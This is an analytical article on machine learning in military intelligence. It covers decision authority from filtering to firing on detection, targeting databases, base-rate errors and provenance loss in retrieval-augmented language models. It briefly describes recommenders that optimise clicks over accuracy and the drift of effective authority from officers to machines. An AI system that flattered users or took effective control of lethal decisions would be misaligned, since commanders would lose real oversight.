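# Machine learning as a consumer of military intelligence and as a decision authority

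## Military intelligence, its customers and the case for machines as customers

Military intelligence is knowledge about foreign forces, places and intentions that a staff gathers and analyses to inform decisions. Soldiers also use the word for the work of producing this knowledge and for the organisations that do it, as in the U.S. Army's doctrine manual *ADP 2-0*. Whoever receives intelligence and acts on it is the intelligence consumer, or customer. For most of history the customer was a person, such as a general, a ship's captain or a minister. Armed forces now use machine learning between the sensors and that person to sort images and reports, pick out what looks important and, in some systems, propose a response.

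The UK Ministry of Defence (2023), in *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations*, distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. Data is raw material that a person or a machine can process. Information is data arranged to convey meaning. Intelligence is the product of directed collection and processing, and its purpose is to show decision-makers threats and opportunities. Because the collection and processing must be directed, a folder of satellite photographs becomes intelligence only when someone analyses it to answer another person's question.

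### One request through the intelligence cycle

Military staffs describe intelligence work as a cycle. The British version has four functions (direction, collection, processing and dissemination), with analysis as a distinct part of processing. The steps overlap in practice, but it helps to follow one request through them in order.

Direction starts with a commander's question. In the Ministry's example, the commander wants to know where the enemy will attack from, and the staff narrow this to whether the enemy has the means to cross the river on the eastern flank. Suppose they then break this down into how many bridging vehicles the enemy has, where they are, and which stretches of bank would bear their weight. Before anyone launches a drone, a requirements manager searches existing databases and asks neighbouring headquarters whether they already have the answers. Only questions that remain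 unanswered go forward for collection. The requirements manager states what the staff need to know and leaves the choice of sensor to a collection manager, who weighs capability, risk and the commander's deadline.

In this case, collection produces a satellite photograph of some long vehicles under trees, a radio message about fuel for an engineer company, intercepted by a listening post, and a villager's report to a patrol about trucks carrying folded metal.

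Processing makes this material usable. Staff log and group it, and specialists interpret it, identifying both the folded metal and the long shapes under the trees as probable bridging equipment. Staff then evaluate each report using NATO's grading system, which assigns a letter from A to F for the reliability of the source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of the information. They grade the two separately because a source's reliability doesn't determine whether a particular report is true. Nobody in the headquarters has dealt with the villager before, so the villager gets an F, which means only that the staff have no basis for judging reliability and doesn't justify discarding the report. The staff also have to watch for circular reporting, in which one original report comes back through several agencies and looks like independent confirmation.

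Analysts then combine this information. They conclude that the enemy has moved an engineer company up to the river, with enough equipment for perhaps one crossing. Assessment goes beyond this description to answer the questions the Ministry lists as "so what?", "what next?" and "what if?". The analyst might write that an attempt to cross near the old ferry is likely within three days. British analysts must use such terms as the standard yardstick defines them. "Likely" means a probability of roughly 55 to 75 per cent, and "realistic possibility" means 40 to just under 50.

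Dissemination gets the answer to the commander in a briefing, on paper or on a screen. The Ministry would rather have 80 per cent of the intelligence on time than all of it too late. The commander then asks a new question, such as whether they could cross at night, and the cycle starts again. *Machine Learning for Intelligence* (Voutaz, 2025), a study for the Swiss defence procurement office, shows this feedback from the decision-maker as a separate sixth step.

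### Who the customer is, and what the analyst adds

The commander at the river is a tactical customer, who needs intelligence for a particular action and whose headquarters usually owns the sensors that supply it. Operational customers run a campaign across a whole area. Strategic customers are governments and national military staffs, who make policy and need warning of war. The United States organises its military intelligence at roughly the same levels. *Defense Primer* (Congressional Research Service, 2024) describes a round-the-clock intelligence centre at the Pentagon for national-level warning, and a joint intelligence operations centre at each combatant command, the headquarters that runs US forces in a region or for a global function. Each joint centre combines national and regional reporting into estimates for its commander.

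The same fact matters for different reasons at different levels of command, because people at each level have different decisions to make. To the commander at the river, the bridging vehicles are a reason to move guns. To the campaign commander they may be a reason to hold back a reserve, and to a minister they may be the first sign that a ceasefire is about to fail.

Most of what an analyst contributes beyond the facts is an interpretation of them. An interview in Stanford HAI's *Re-Imagining Espionage in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of trucks on a bridge, where satellites and algorithms count the trucks well but people are needed to work out why they are there. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, an article in the CIA's professional journal, calls this work "sensemaking" and includes in it forming hypotheses, choosing between rival interpretations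 and drawing out dissent.

The analyst also tells the customer how far to rely on the answer. ODNI's *ICD 203*, the directive that sets analytic standards for US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, including how old the information is and whether it still holds. They must also state how likely an event is and how confident they are in the basis for that judgement. An analyst may think a crossing 70 per cent likely but have low confidence in the figure because it rests on one photograph and a villager's account. A customer who receives only the figure is missing information that might have changed the decision.

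The UK Ministry of Defence calls judgement "a purely human skill", which is a definition, not a finding. In the same document's section on dissemination, the ministry anticipates a learning system that will predict which information is most relevant and important and send it to the right user at the right time. This fits a little awkwardly with the definition, because deciding what is relevant to a commander is itself a fairly consequential judgement.

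### Vinci's thesis

CNAS's *The Coming Revolution in Intelligence Affairs* (2020) summarises an essay for *Foreign Affairs* by Anthony Vinci, the first chief technology officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency that analyses satellite imagery. Vinci argued that machines would stop being merely tools for collecting and analysing intelligence and would become "intelligence consumers, decision-makers, and even targets of other machine intelligence operations". Machines would spy on other machines to find out what those machines were about to do, though the ultimate subject would remain human politics and human wars.

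The case for machines as customers rests on speed, scale, complexity and competition. Sensors produce more than analysts can look at. The NGA estimated in 2017 that the data available to its analysts would grow a millionfold in five years. Events move faster than a staff can brief them, and the connections between them are too many for one person to hold in mind. If one side automates and the other waits for a human to read the report, the side that waits loses, so neither can wait. Vinci used hedge funds to explain this to Deborah Kalb in *Q&A with Anthony Vinci* (2025). Traders once read everything they could about a company, but after some funds let machines do the quantitative analysis, the rest had to follow.

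The three pressures don't all support the same conclusion. Scale is a good reason to let a machine sort the intelligence, but the customer for the results is still a person. Only speed is a direct reason to let the machine decide, and it matters most when there is very little time, as when one drone has to evade another. A staff planning next week's strikes has more time. The hedge-fund comparison is also imperfect, because a trading model has one aim, profit, and its results are soon known. Military decisions serve several aims at once, some of them political, and evidence that a decision was wrong may arrive late or never.

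A different objection starts from what customers do with intelligence. Gregory Treverton is a former chair of the US National Intelligence Council, which writes the government's most senior estimates. In *A Revolution in Intelligence Affairs?*, Treverton describes first thinking of those papers as the council's product, then realising that the real product was its officers, "people, not paper". In a study of the President's Daily Brief, Treverton found that senior officials liked the document but liked the briefers better, because a briefer opened a conversation. Treverton still expects AI to be useful for catching facts that agencies hold but have forgotten. But if the value lies in the conversation, a machine looks like a poor customer, because a model takes the input it gets, while a commander has purposes and can ask the briefer why the source should be believed or what would change the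 estimate.

Half of this objection has weakened since 2020, because language models can now ask follow-up questions and software agents built on them can request more data. The other half still holds, because asking the right question depends on knowing what the decision is for. A commander's aim shifts during an operation, which is why British doctrine has commanders continually review their intelligence priorities. A model works to whatever objective people have given it, so someone has to notice when that objective is out of date. Defenders of Vinci can fairly answer that some aims hardly shift. A system that shoots down incoming missiles does not need to discuss its aim with a briefer. The thesis is therefore strongest for narrow, fast tasks with a settled aim.

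Vinci has since gone further in his 2025 book, *The Fourth Intelligence Revolution*. Gerstell's *From OSS to AI* quotes its forecast that automation will grow "until we reach a point where machines spy on machines". The publisher's description on Hoopla describes a future in which machines create most intelligence for other machines. No one writes or reads a report in the example Vinci gave on *From the Crows' Nest*, a podcast from the Association of Old Crows, an electronic warfare trade body. One autonomous drone films another and passes the result to a third, which jams or attacks.

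In the same conversation, which JED's *How AI and Everyday Citizens Are Reshaping American Espionage* (2025) summarised that December, Vinci predicted that AI would touch more than 90 per cent of all intelligence in less than five years. Even a report that a human wrote from a machine translation would count towards that figure. He then urged the agencies to adopt the much more ambitious goal of having AI *do* 90 per cent of intelligence. He expected a smaller share in military operations, which still need soldiers and sailors. He answered the complaint that AI makes errors by saying that people make them too, and that agencies should work out how to weigh the risk and then start using the systems daily.

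By August 2026, according to Small Wars Journal's *The New Era of Global Espionage* (2026), Vinci wanted US agencies to go "all in" and make AI responsible for the work from collection to dissemination. Humans would mainly do quality control, much as senior analysts now check junior analysts' drafts. He has a commercial interest in this because he co-founded Vico, a company that automates intelligence analysis. Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, liked the book but noted that most of its examples come from satellite imagery, with fewer from intercepted signals and human spies. Vinci worked in imagery, and counting objects in pictures is the sort of task that suits machines best.

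The best fact supporting Vinci, which he gave Kalb, is that the director of NGA has spoken of the agency publishing reports that "no human hands have touched". This shows a machine producing intelligence, but people may still read those reports and decide what to do. Evidence for machines as customers has to come from the end of the intelligence cycle, where a person or machine acts on the intelligence.

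### Models, rules and context

Vinci mostly speaks of "AI" in general. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that the word covers so many military systems that a criticism of one often doesn't apply to another. Four narrower terms cover most of the discussion in this field.

A *learned model* is one whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data. Engineers might train one on thousands of labelled satellite images until it can mark bridging vehicles in new images, without writing down what a bridging vehicle looks like.

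A *rule-based model* consists of conditions, weights or thresholds that people wrote in advance. A crude but complete example is "Raise an alert if more than five heavy vehicles stop within two kilometres of the river." Rule-based and learned models often work together. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a data platform from the US company Palantir, in which learned models detect objects and user-written rules can then trigger notifications.

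A *decision-support system* is software that processes information and offers options or recommendations to a person who decides. These systems date from the 1970s, and the early ones ran on elaborate decision trees. Software that shows a commander three ways to defend a river, with the expected losses for each, is a decision-support system whether learned models or hand-written rules produced the numbers.

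*Operational context* means the facts and purposes that give a piece of intelligence its meaning for a decision. It includes dates, sources, the local use of a place, the commander's aim, the enemy's intent, law and politics. Suppose a flood has washed away a road bridge and military engineers have come to replace it for the town. A photograph of their vehicles would look the same as one taken during preparations for an attack. A detector that labels the vehicles "bridging equipment" would be correct, but the inference that an attack is coming would be wrong, and nothing in the image would reveal the error.

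### Who decides

Decision authority is the power to settle what happens. *Formal* authority comes from law or doctrine, such as a rule that only a named officer may approve a strike. *Effective* authority belongs to whatever determines the outcome in practice. Whoever holds formal authority usually holds effective authority too, but effective authority can shift without a change in regulations. If an officer has ten minutes to review forty proposals from a machine and approves them all, the officer holds the formal authority, but most of the effective authority lies with the machine and the people who built and configured it.

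A rough scale, running from the least formal delegation to the most, helps to place particular systems.

| Step | What the machine does | At the river |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Passes on some material and holds back the rest | Sends an analyst 40 of 4,000 images |
| Nominate | Puts forward a particular object or event for attention | Marks one vehicle as a possible target |
| Rank | Puts the candidates in order | Lists twelve vehicles by apparent importance |
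| Recommend | Proposes a course of action | Suggests shelling the first vehicle tonight |
| Act unless stopped | Carries out the action if nobody cancels it in time | Fires at 02:00 unless an officer intervenes |
| Act | Carries out the action without waiting for anyone | Fires on detection |

A single product can cover several rows. The Maven Smart System, a US platform built by Palantir, combines intelligence feeds, model detections and targeting steps on one screen.

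A machine can hold considerable effective authority when it only filters, ranks or presents information, although Vinci's description of machines as decision-makers more readily suggests a drone that fires on detection. An officer can reject a recommendation, but nobody can overrule a filter about an image they never saw. If staff have time for only the first five entries, the ranking determines what they consider. Wood and colleagues also point to framing effects, the psychological finding that the way options are presented changes which one people choose, so even a system that only sets out alternatives can influence the decision. Time pressure makes all of this worse, because hurried customers will rely on whatever is at the top of the screen. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It* describes policymakers who already take in intelligence alongside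 social media and operational updates, and who often decide before the traditional briefing reaches them.

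## How learned models take in intelligence and turn it into scores

Before software can filter or rank intelligence, someone has to record it in a form a computer can read. In the United States, the oldest part of that material is foundational military intelligence, the standing records on foreign forces, bases and buildings that planners use to draw up target lists. Drones, satellites and listening posts constantly add live feeds, and learned models turn both the records and the feeds into labels, lists and scores.

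### What a standing record holds

The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps these records in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). A Joint Chiefs of Staff guide for targeting students, now more than a decade old, describes MIDB as a group of databases that copy their contents to one another across hundreds of sites. It contains the target lists and the no-strike lists of places that forces must not attack. The information is stored in tables with fixed columns, so staff can quickly find every radio station in a country, for example. Anything that doesn't fit a column goes into free text.

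The Joint Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016; discussed in Aftergood, 2016) sets out what a target record should contain, though some details may have changed since. A record for a building starts with an identification number, the coordinates of the building's centre and a category code for its main function. Most of the rest is free-text remarks that describe the building, explain why it matters to the enemy and note anything nearby that a strike might harm. Other remarks cover sources and "intelligence gaps", meaning what the analysts don't know.

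The instruction gives a sample record for a communications relay centre in "Country X". Much of the description is tentative. The site has a "possible" television relay and a "probable" radio station, and it "probably" draws its power from the regional grid. According to one remark, as many as six civilians may work there during the day. Another remark lists the votes of four intelligence agencies that checked the record. The CIA and the DIA agreed with it, the National Security Agency abstained, and the NGA agreed but commented that an "Unidentified Area" on a graphic from 2008 should read "Recreation Area", and that the record should list it among the things a strike might harm. That comment is probably the most important part of the record for avoiding civilian deaths, but it appears near the bottom of a free-text field.

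Two of the fields are easy to misread. Each remark opens with a "date of last information", which the instruction defines as the date when someone created or revised the remark. An analyst who rewrites a description in 2012 from a 2008 photograph therefore gives it a 2012 date. Analysts have to select a confidence level by hand, and if they don't, the system enters "Truth Cannot Be Judged". A later reader can't tell whether the analyst found the evidence inconclusive or skipped the field.

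Only the organisation designated as the "responsible producer" can change the main record for a building or military unit, and everyone else must send it a request. This keeps bad information out, but it also slows corrections, and records on places that nobody expected to fight over can get very old. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, a Bloomberg investigation from June 2026, cites a former senior official who said some targeting data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. Starting in 2017, when war with North Korea looked possible, staff needed more than a year to update several thousand targets there.

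### The replacement that is running late

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in *Defense Intelligence* (2020) that MIDB could no longer meet demand. GAO described a database more than 20 years old that people updated by hand. The database had no information on cyberspace or space, and too little capacity for all the data forces needed to store. It could show an enemy's units and their bases, but it couldn't follow the units once they moved.

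In 2018, the DIA had begun work on a successor, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System, or MARS. The agency wants MARS to take in data automatically, track moving units, flag anomalies and draw on public information that MIDB leaves out. The DIA planned five modules, covering infrastructure, military forces, cyberspace, space and technical data on foreign equipment. A basic version of the infrastructure module came out in May 2020.

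GAO raised concerns about MARS that directly affect the data models will later take in. The DIA planned to let anyone in defence intelligence add or update records, which would remove the old bottleneck, but GAO found it unclear how the agency would check their quality in good time. GAO also warned that the DIA might struggle to validate its algorithms in a way that analysts could understand, because the technology for doing so was immature. The plan called for roughly ten descriptive tags on each data set that MARS shares with other systems, which is a sensibly short list when hundreds of systems have to work together. GAO does not list the tags, so it is unclear whether they include the reliability of the source.

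Those hundreds of systems are one reason the changeover is hard. The Joint Staff estimated that modernising just three targeting systems to take full advantage of MARS would cost $155 million. In October 2024, Defense One's *DIA's AI-powered intel repository will be fully operational about a year late* reported that the DIA expected MARS to be fully operational in 2026. By June 2026 the full shift to MARS was years behind schedule, according to the Los Angeles Times, and both databases were in use.

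The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still describes MIDB as the authoritative repository and the national database for target lists and no-strike lists. LB.ua's *СЗРУ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the DIA's annual conference that August, describes MARS as a priority source on foreign weapons and military capabilities, and says a "Common Intelligence Feed" combines its data with other agencies' data. Both descriptions can be true, since an analyst studying a foreign missile may well start with MARS while a planner drawing up a target list still depends on MIDB. But while both systems are running, staff have to keep both up to date.

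Some of the most useful information never reaches the official targeting database. At least two of the tools in which analysts write remarks about imagery have historically had no connection to it. A remark in one such tool never reached commanders before a US missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026. Just Security reports that the DIA's target coding still labelled the building as part of a military installation at the time.

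### Live feeds and the matching problem

Some of Maven's inputs are standing records that may go years without a change, but others change by the second. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reports in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024 at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown significantly since. The feeds include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents, and many come from equipment with its own data format. Analysts used to move results from one system to another, sometimes as printouts, whereas Maven shows everything on a single map. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Drew Cukor, the founding director of the project behind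 Maven, recalled that analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. His estimate is that of an advocate, but it suggests why commands wanted the product.

The Pentagon's digital and AI office works with about 800 data sources across the department, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026). Greg Ryckman, a deputy director at the DIA, said in 2026 that valuable intelligence was still stuck in disconnected systems and that analytical tools didn't always work together, ExecutiveGov reported.

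Even when two reports appear on the same map, a person or program has to work out whether they concern the same object. Buildings are easier to match because each has an identification number in MIDB, but new reports rarely include it, so software has to compare names, positions and functions. The software usually estimates how much more often a given similarity occurs between reports about the same object than between reports about different objects.

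Suppose an intercepted message mentions a relay station, and MIDB lists 10,000 sites that could be the one. The name in the message resembles the name of one site. If names match this well in 80 per cent of true pairs and 2 per cent of false ones, the resemblance multiplies the odds that this is the right site by 40. The position also fits, as it would in 90 per cent of true pairs and 0.1 per cent of false ones, which multiplies the odds by another 900. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, together they multiply the odds by 36,000. The odds started at 1 to 9,999, so they are now about 3.6 to 1. That is a probability of 78 per cent, which leaves a 22 per cent chance that the software has picked the wrong site.

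Vehicles are harder to match because they move and have no number in a database. If a drone sees a lorry at 10:00 and a satellite sees one 12 kilometres down the road at 10:20, it could be the same lorry doing 36 kilometres an hour. It probably is on an empty desert track, but on a busy motorway dozens of other lorries would fit the second sighting just as well.

Matching software can make two kinds of error. If it fails to link two sightings of one launcher, the enemy appears to have two launchers. If it links sightings of two different vehicles, they appear as one vehicle, apparently confirmed by two sources. The second error can also happen with buildings, when a report about a house next to a barracks is added to the barracks' record. The Joint Staff instruction directs commands to look for overlapping outlines and for multiple identification numbers that should be one, and to have the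 producers consolidate them. Consolidation is right for duplicates but wrong for a building that no longer belongs to a base.

### What goes into the models and what comes out

Four kinds of learned model process most of this material. Engineers train the first three, and some versions of the fourth, in broadly the same way. They give the model an example, compare its output with a label they treat as the right answer, and adjust the model's internal numbers to bring the two closer. After many rounds the model reproduces the labels fairly well, so its output depends heavily on what the labels were.

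| Model | What goes in | What comes out | What the labels were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detector | An image or a frame of video | Boxes, each with a name such as "truck" and a score | Boxes and names that people added to earlier images |
| Text extractor | A written report or a transcript | A list of people, places and dates, and the links between them | Passages in which people had marked those items |
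| Recommender | New reports, and a history of what analysts read | A short ordered list of reports for one analyst | Clicks, reading time and ratings |
| Behaviour model | Logs of movement, contacts or computer use | A score for a person or a site | Known past cases, or none if the model only measures departures from normal |

**Object detection.** Detectors are useful because there are more images than analysts can review. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that a single analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of its imagery. In Maven, detectors put yellow boxes around potential targets in a video feed. People then confirm or reject each label, which catches false alarms but not targets the detector missed.

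Grossman and Goldman (2026), in *From Data to Victory*, describe a model that assigns each image a type from a fixed list, such as jeep, truck or tank, or labels it "none of these." If mobile cranes aren't on the list, the model can only label one as a listed type or as none of them. The labels also record only what the annotators could see, not what a vehicle was there to do.

A detector's score of 0.9 can be read as a 90 per cent probability only if engineers have checked that nine in ten boxes with that score are right. The pictures must also resemble the ones they checked, since accuracy can fall in new conditions.

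**Text extraction.** An extractor turns sentences into entries in a table. Suppose the patrol's report on the villager at the river reads: "A man we had not met before says his cousin may have seen trucks carrying folded metal near the old ferry on Tuesday." The extractor produces a vehicle type (truck), a place (old ferry) and a date (Tuesday), all correct. It leaves out that the man is a stranger, that he is repeating what his cousin told him and that the cousin wasn't sure. Designers can add fields for hearsay and doubt, but then someone has to mark both in thousands of training sentences, which is slower than marking place names. Large language models can do the same job from a written instruction, without a purpose-built set of labels.

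**Recommendation.** A recommender chooses reports for an analyst who hasn't searched for anything. The Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, a US research centre, has challenged researchers to produce a "tailored daily report" for every intelligence worker, in the style of the President's Daily Brief. *The AI Learns to Lie to Please You* (Stray, 2023) examines what could go wrong. The designers want the recommender to choose the most relevant reports, but relevance depends on an analyst's goals, which a computer can't observe. Commercial recommenders therefore learn mainly from behaviour such as clicks. A click shows that someone opened a report, but not that the report was accurate or changed anyone's mind for the better.

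Stray's main concern is a feedback loop. People tend to click on whatever is at the top of a list. If the software treats those clicks as a sign of quality, it will move the same report up for other analysts, who will click on it too, until the whole office has read it. The loop may also affect collection, because analysts help to decide what agencies collect next. If they have been reading mostly about one missile programme, they are likely to ask for more about it, and the extra reports make the programme look bigger still. Stray compares this with former CIA analyst Paul Pillar's account of US intelligence before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Pillar describes analysts as facing a field of rocks, with too many to turn over. Policymakers kept urging them to look under certain rocks, and the number of resulting reports made whatever lay there seem like a larger part of the problem than it was.

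Recommenders could plausibly narrow the interests of intelligence analysts, but Stray offers no measurements from a working intelligence recommender and acknowledges that causal evidence from real platforms is scarce. Experiments with music recommendations have shown that random early rankings can reinforce themselves. The evidence that recommenders narrow people's interests comes largely from simulations, which typically assume that people come to prefer whatever they have already seen. Stray's remedy is to have people rate samples of the output against analytic standards and to train on those ratings as well, which would take a lot of skilled analysts' time.

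**Behaviour scoring.** Grossman and Goldman describe a model that analyses how people use a computer network and scores each user on how likely they are to be an insider threat. Similar methods can apply to places. When the DIA asked future users what they wanted from MARS, one request was to see a facility's pattern of activity over time, so they could tell what was normal there.

Labels are a serious problem here because there are few confirmed spies to learn from. Engineers can add people whom investigators only suspected, but the score will then partly measure who tends to attract suspicion. They can also do without labels and have the model measure how unusual someone's behaviour is. A spy copying files at three in the morning would get a high score, but so would a colleague who has just started working nights. The same method would give a high score to a barracks that suddenly filled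 with lorries, whatever the lorries were for.

### What the conversion leaves out

Suppose an engineer wants a model to rank every communications site in Country X by how useful it would be to strike. The model needs a row of values for each site. In the Joint Staff's sample record for the relay centre, the category code, coordinates, date and vetting status fit easily into columns, but the words "possible" and "probable" and the mention of the six civilian workers do not. A column headed "vetted" would reduce the NGA's comment about the recreation area to a yes, and would either count the abstention as a yes or leave it out.

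Values that do fit can still change meaning when they are converted to numbers. NATO grades source reliability with six letters. E means that the staff know the source to be unreliable, while F, the villager's grade, means "unknown". Numbering the letters from one to six, the obvious approach, would therefore rank the villager below a source known to be unreliable. Giving F its own column easily fixes this, but someone on the engineering team has to know what F means.

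Missing entries can do more damage. If no agency raises a concern about civilians or civilian buildings near a target, the instruction requires staff to enter "No Collateral Damage Considerations Submitted During IC Vetting". A careful officer will see that this describes what the agencies submitted and gives little information about what is near the target, but a program that counts the nearby hazards in each record will record zero, as it would for a site in the middle of a desert.

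Machine learning is not solely responsible for this loss. The standard MIDB products listed in the old student guide include a list of facilities by country and category and, separately, the same list "with remarks", so officers could already print the list without remarks. The shorter version is useful because nobody can compare 10,000 free-text descriptions by different authors, and a ranking needs a common measure. Learned models don't have to discard the remarks. Some can take them as input, and any screen can link a score to the record it came from.

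An officer who receives a bare list of sites knows that details are missing and can ask for them, and the Joint Staff's standard record has a field for the author's telephone number. A ranking model computes a score from whatever columns it has, and the score looks the same whether the missing remarks were trivial or vital. According to Grossman and Goldman, scores typically feed into another system, which acts when a score crosses a threshold. That system is two steps removed from the remarks.

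### Base rates, and what a second source adds

A very accurate detector can still be wrong about most of the things it flags if what it is meant to detect is rare.

Suppose a region has 100,000 vehicles, of which 200 are missile launchers, and a detector flags 90 per cent of the launchers and 1 per cent of the other 99,800 vehicles. It will find 180 launchers, miss 20 and raise 998 false alarms, so only about 15 per cent of its 1,178 flags will be correct. The detector's overall accuracy of 99 per cent is misleading, because a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99.8 per cent of the vehicles correctly.

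The same result follows from odds, as in the relay-station example. The odds that a random vehicle is a launcher are 200 to 99,800, or 1 to 499. This starting frequency is the *base rate*. A launcher is 90 times as likely to be flagged as another vehicle (90 per cent against 1 per cent), so a flag raises the odds to 90 to 499. This greatly improves the odds, but a flagged vehicle is still much more likely to be something else.

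Whether 15 per cent is good enough depends on how the flags are used. They are very useful to an analyst, who can check 1,178 vehicles instead of 100,000 and still find most of the launchers. Using them as a target list would be disastrous, because about 85 per cent of the flagged vehicles are not launchers.

A second source can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose another sensor, with the same error rates and independent mistakes, examines the 1,178 flagged vehicles. It confirms 90 per cent of the 180 launchers, which is 162, and 1 per cent of the 998 false alarms, which is about 10. Now 94 per cent of the remaining flags are right, but 18 more launchers are missed, for a total of 38. A much weaker source also helps. If radio intercepts pick up 60 per cent of launchers and wrongly flag 5 per cent of other vehicles, requiring the first sensor and the intercepts to agree leaves 108 launchers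 and about 50 false alarms, so roughly 68 per cent of the flags are right.

This result depends on the two sensors making errors independently. Suppose the second sensor is another camera, with software trained on the same images as the first. Both may mistake the same cranes and fuel tankers for launchers. If the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms, 499 of them remain alongside the 162 launchers, and only 25 per cent of the flags are correct. The worst case is circular reporting, where the second report repeats the first and adds no information.

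| Method | Launchers flagged | Other vehicles flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 180 | 998 | 15% |
| Detector and a copy of its own report | 180 | 998 | 15% |
| Two sensors that share half their false alarms | 162 | 499 | 25% |
| Detector and independent radio intercepts | 108 | 50 | 68% |
| One detector, in an area where 1 vehicle in 20 is a launcher | 90 | 19 | 83% |
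| Two equally good, independent sensors | 162 | 10 | 94% |

The row for the smaller area involves no second sensor. Suppose an analyst knows where the enemy's missile brigade trains, and points the detector at an area with 2,000 vehicles, 100 of them launchers. The detector is no better than before, but 83 per cent of its flags are now right because the base rate of launchers is higher in this area. The search will miss the other 100 launchers, which are elsewhere.

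To use any of these figures, staff need to know which row applies to their case. This depends on the *provenance* of the information, meaning where each report came from and whether two reports share an origin. In MIDB, provenance goes in the free-text remark on sources.

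## Language models that read and write intelligence reports

Provenance is easy to lose when the same software reads the sources and writes the report. A large language model is a learned model that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It can answer an analyst's question in full sentences, using documents from several agencies, and then turn the answer into a finished report, whereas a text extractor only fills in the columns of a table.

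### From a question to an answer

A model's training can't include last night's intercepts, so engineers connect the model to a search system. The usual design is *retrieval-augmented generation*, which has three steps: retrieval, combination and generation. Suppose an analyst asks whether the cargo of an invented freighter, the *Halcyon*, could support a nuclear weapons programme.

For retrieval, software has already cut every document into passages of a few hundred words and turned each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software turns the question into a vector q in the same way and compares it with each passage vector d:

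similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

The result is close to 1 when the two have similar meanings and close to 0 when they have little in common. The software removes anything the analyst isn't cleared to see and passes the best passages, perhaps ten, to the language model.

Those ten include the ship's manifest, which lists 40 vacuum pumps, and a public article about the use of vacuum pumps in uranium enrichment. They also include an intercepted call in which a trading company promises a delivery to a weapons institute. The company's name resembles that of the firm due to receive the pumps. A customs record in the same holdings shows that this firm sold similar pumps to dairy farms last year. That record ranks 60th because it is about milking machines and the question was about nuclear weapons, so the model never receives it.

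To combine the ten passages, the software puts them into a single prompt with the question. Even if every passage is accurate, the model's answer may treat the trading company and the receiving firm as one business, although no passage establishes this and nobody has estimated the probability that they are the same.

To generate text, the model computes a probability for each possible next word, given the prompt and the words so far, then selects one and repeats. These probabilities concern wording, so "The *Halcyon* is carrying pumps for a nuclear weapons programme" may be a very natural sentence after those passages and still be false. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the pumps are suitable for enrichment, a 60 per cent chance, if so, that the two companies are the same, and a 50 per cent chance, given both, that this shipment is for the institute. The chance that all three are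 true is then 21 per cent, which US analysts would have to call "unlikely".

In this example, the unsupported inference enters at the combination step. Retrieval had left out the best evidence against it, and generation then turned a one-in-five possibility into an unqualified statement.

These systems are also useful because they can combine information. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* quotes a hypothetical from Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom. A system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans could work out which units are likely to be unready in the next 60 days, even though no single document contained that assessment. An analyst would want the same kind of answer about an enemy, but could not tell whether the inference was sound just by reading it on the screen.

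### What the models do, and whose they are

CSIS, drawing partly on unpublished Palantir documents, describes several language-model tools in the Maven Smart System. Maven Threads works on documents the analyst uploads, so the analyst does some of the retrieval by choosing them. Agent Studio provides assistants that can use an organisation's own information and tools, and Maven Logic lets staff build functions around a language model without writing code. Another feature helps staff decide which intelligence they may share with allies.

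Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief at the NGA, has said that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of detections from image models. An anonymous NGA official credited language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Neither figure measures accuracy. *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, an October 2026 BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline, cites someone who had seen a Palantir demonstration as saying that officials frequently used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors.

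Much less is public about the DIA's tools. The agency's plans for MARS include little about drafting reports. In 2019 the DIA tried generative AI in a project called Sable Spear, for which a Silicon Valley firm analysed unclassified data on Chinese fentanyl trafficking. Fortune (2024) reported that the results far exceeded those of human-only analysis. The CIA has been more open about OSIRIS, which, according to The Cipher Brief, summarises open sources and lets analysts ask follow-up questions through a chatbot.

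The companies supplying AI models for classified networks changed during 2026. Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on those networks, and its model Claude powered Maven's language tools. Early in the year, Anthropic refused to drop contract terms against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, as saying that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other vendors and that Maven had moved "months ago". But several sources told the BBC that Claude was still in use in late September, including in operations against Iran, and described it as embedded in Maven. The accounts conflict, unless the main system had moved while some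 users or functions had not.

On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that the department says it has now stopped using the company's products. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which owns xAI, have agreements to supply classified networks. Michael told reporters that Maven users preferred newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, so both models have evidently reached Maven. It is unclear from his remarks whether Google's Gemini has.

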